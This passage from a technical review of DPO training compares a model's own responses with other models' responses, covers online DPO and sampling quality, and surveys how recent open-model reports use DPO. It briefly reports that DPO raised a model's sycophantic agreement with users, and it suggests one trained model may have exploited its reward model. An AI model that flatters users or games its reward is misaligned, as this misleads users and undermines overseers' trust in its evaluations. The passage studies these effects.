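Fresh responses also didn't preserve skills that the training prompts left out. Online DPO on WildChat alone lowered MATH500 accuracy from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on WildChat and math prompts together raised it to 57.3%. The Arena-Hard score was 57.1%, which was also higher than with WildChat alone.

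### When other models' responses work better

All of these experiments started from one capable chat model. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* tested five more varied models, and some did better with responses from other models. Each model went through two rounds of DPO. In each round, it trained either on other models' responses from UltraFeedback or on two new responses of its own to the same prompts. A small preference model, PairRM, labelled every pair. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

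| Source of responses | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr 7B | Phi-2 (2.7B) | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Pythia 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% | 5.4% | 1.8% |
| Others' (one round) | 27.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 7.2% | 1.3% |
| Own (one round) | 34.0% | 13.7% | 4.2% | 4.9% | 1.0% |
| Others', then others' | 27.8% | 23.8% | 6.4% | 9.3% | 2.5% |
| Others', then own | 40.6% | 33.3% | 4.9% | 7.7% | 2.0% |
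| Own, then others' | 36.4% | 22.2% | 5.7% | 7.1% | 2.8% |
| Own, then own | 44.5% | 19.2% | 5.6% | 5.8% | 2.2% |

Llama always did better when trained on its own responses. Zephyr, which had only been through supervised fine-tuning, did best with a round of training on other models' responses followed by a round on its own. The three weakest models did better with other models' responses in every comparison, but most of those differences were below two points on a benchmark of 805 prompts, and none of these models became good at the task.

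The paper explains this with the two training stages mentioned in the previous section. A model that rarely writes good answers needs varied responses to learn what people prefer, while a better model can often write the high-quality responses it needs.

The paper also reports training Zephyr on pairs written by Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to separate the effects of these properties from the effect of who wrote the responses. A judge rated Llama's responses above UltraFeedback's preferred ones 59% of the time, but the two responses in each Llama pair were more alike than those in UltraFeedback's pairs. In the first round of training, Llama's pairs raised Zephyr's win rate to only 13.5%, compared with 20.8% for UltraFeedback's. After a first round on UltraFeedback, a second round on Llama's pairs raised the win rate to 29.3%, compared with 23.8% for a second round on UltraFeedback.

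This result shows that quality alone doesn't explain the difference, but it is weaker evidence that variety helps. The paper measures variety by the difference in log-probability between the two responses in a pair, which is closer to a measure of how much they contrast. The second UltraFeedback round also seems to have reused the pairs from the first. This repetition may partly explain why the second round's gain was small, since the same pairs added 8.5 points when Zephyr had first trained on its own responses and only 3.0 when it had already trained on them.

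The paper also gives a test for choosing the training data. For each prompt, PairRM compares each of the model's two responses with each of the two existing ones. If the model's responses win most of these comparisons, the test selects them as training data. Before DPO, Llama's responses won 62% of comparisons, Zephyr's 40% and Phi-2's 23%, and the test picked the better source for all three. It was wrong for Zephyr after a round of training on its own responses, when the model won 58% of comparisons but gained more from UltraFeedback. Running the test on 2,000 prompts takes about 3% of the computation of one pass of DPO training.

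By this test, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct would probably also be in the second stage, so the benefits that Lanchantin and colleagues found from refreshing may not extend to much weaker starting models.

### Which responses a DPO step makes more likely

Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, derive a condition that helps explain why the source of responses matters. Under their assumptions, a small DPO step makes a response more likely if

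true win rate > win rate implied by the model

The true rate and the implied rate both cover the response's comparisons with its opponents in the data. The true rate comes from the labellers' preferences, and the implied rate comes from the model's implicit rewards. The change is proportional to the gap between the two rates and to how often the response appears.

At the start of training, every implicit reward is zero and every implied win rate is 50%. A response that actually wins 70% of its comparisons therefore becomes more likely. If training overshoots and the implied rate reaches 80%, the next step makes the response less likely.

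Whether DPO makes an answer more likely depends on both the answer's quality and the quality of the answers it is compared with. A mediocre answer that wins 90% of its comparisons with poor answers will gain probability at first, but it will lose probability if it is later compared with good answers and wins only 20%. As the model improves, its new samples are better answers to compare against, so DPO stops raising the probability of answers that only beat weak ones.

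The condition describes only the direct effect of a response's own comparisons. If a preferred response appears in just one pair, its observed win rate is 100%, which is higher than any rate the model can imply. The condition then predicts that the response's probability always rises, but in likelihood displacement it falls. Kim, Bai and colleagues attribute the difference to similar responses affecting one another through the network's shared weights. In their test, the preferred response gained probability when they trained on one pair, but many preferred responses lost probability when they trained on a large set. The one-token experiments in the section on refusals showed that training on a single pair can also lower the preferred response's probability.

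They also tested better samples on an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model. The model generated 16 responses to each UltraFeedback prompt. A reward model scored these and the original preferred response, and the highest-scoring one became the new preferred response. They then repeated the process with the newly trained model. The model beat ordinary DPO in 52.7% of comparisons after one round and 58.6% after two.

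These gains are less convincing than they look, because the same reward model chose the training responses and judged the comparisons. Over the second round, accuracy fell from 76.2% to 68.6% on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, and from 80.8% to 77.0% on school mathematics. Kim, Bai and colleagues see no consistent evidence that the model was exploiting the reward model, but the drop on IFEval suggests that it may have been.

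### A task with only sixteen possible answers

For ordinary text, nobody can list everything a model might write. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Why Sample What You Can Enumerate?*, studied a task where every possible output can be listed. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model chooses which of four analysis tools to run on a DNA sequence, and a second, frozen model uses the results to answer a multiple-choice question. There are 16 possible selections, including running no tools, so the researchers could compute the probability of each one and find its reward in advance.

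DPO was always trained to prefer the selection with the highest reward, but it still learned to use almost no tools. Its best accuracy in any run was 39.3%, the same as with no tools at all. Supervised training reached 42.2% and GRPO 45.5%, while a method that trains on all 16 selections at once reached 52.6%. Choosing the best selection for each question would give 77.4%.

The reward included a small bonus for using fewer tools, and "no tools" was the preferred response in 58% of the pairs. Liu, Ma and colleagues argue that a model can satisfy a pairwise loss by always choosing the most common winner. But that choice is wrong for the other 42% of pairs, so a model that used the question could reach a lower loss. The collapse looks more like a failure to learn the differences between questions than a necessary result of the loss. The researchers didn't try DPO with fresh samples, which might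 have helped.

The exact probabilities also show how much the decoding rule matters. After supervised training, the model gave "no tools" an average probability of 42%, but "no tools" was the most likely selection for 93% of questions. Random sampling would therefore choose that option less than half as often as always taking the most likely selection.

Fresh samples don't always give the model something to learn from. GRPO draws six selections for each question and learns nothing from them if all six earn the same reward. This would happen for 0.2% of questions if the model chose at random, but for 21% after GRPO training, even with a more finely graded reward than GRPO used. If a model gives 95% of its probability to selections with the same reward, six samples will all earn that reward 74% of the time. In half of the cases where GRPO training had removed the signal, the model was getting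 the question wrong, so more samples from the same model would often have repeated the mistake. Training on two randomly chosen selections at a time, with the full method's loss function, reached 49.6%, which is better than GRPO with six of the model's own selections.

### DPO in current training pipelines

Recent reports on open models differ in where they place DPO and where the responses come from. *Olmo 3* (2025) puts DPO between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning and describes it as a way to improve capabilities beyond what supervised training can. Many of its pairs combine a response from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with one from the 0.6-billion-parameter version. The idea, called delta learning, is that the difference in quality within a pair matters more than the quality of either response. A model that gains nothing more from imitating the larger model's responses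 may still learn from the difference between the two.

According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), the Olmo 3 data contain 125,000 of these Qwen pairs, another 125,000 pairs judged by a GPT model, and 10,000 from multi-turn conversations. The study also found a side effect in the 7-billion-parameter model's generated text. The rate of sycophantic agreement, or siding with users to please them, more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through reinforcement learning. Training on the Qwen pairs alone increased the rate more than training on the GPT-judged pairs alone.

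Gains from such pairs can also depend on the type of model. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes using DPO on Olmo 3's reasoning pairs to train a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks. At first, DPO lowered the model's benchmark accuracy below its level after supervised training, although the same recipe did not lower a conventional model's accuracy in this way. After the developers switched off the mechanisms that spread tokens evenly across the subnetworks, DPO improved response quality without harming reasoning.

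Other developers have moved to online DPO. After supervised training, the model in *Ministral 3* (2026) writes two responses to each prompt, and a reward model ranks them. The report describes the results as significantly better than with supervised training or offline DPO, and online training as particularly important for preventing responses that never end. This makes sense because a fixed dataset is unlikely to contain the new model's own endless responses, whereas online training can find and reject them.

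*Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium Technical Report* (2026) also uses online DPO, but trains on the reward model's confidence that one response is better, rather than only on which response scored higher. If the reward model gives the better response a 55% chance of winning, the loss is lowest at a margin of 0.2. At 95%, the best margin is 2.9. Training therefore has a target beyond which it stops widening the margin, much as in IPO. The finished model scored 62.4% on a newer version of Arena-Hard, but that score alone can't show how much this stage added.

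*Thomson* (2026) describes two rounds of DPO before reinforcement learning, meant to give it a good starting point with fewer resources. The first covers a broad mix of tasks. The second trains the model on long research tasks that use tools, with texts of up to 64,000 tokens.

In *Apertus 1.5* (2026), DPO comes after reinforcement learning. The 8-billion-parameter model gets only online DPO, while the 70-billion-parameter model trains on fixed pairs before online DPO, a step the report says improved it across the board. Online DPO keeps the prompts from those pairs but discards the responses. If weaker models need other models' responses more, as the two-stage account suggests, the smaller model would seem the better candidate for the fixed pairs.
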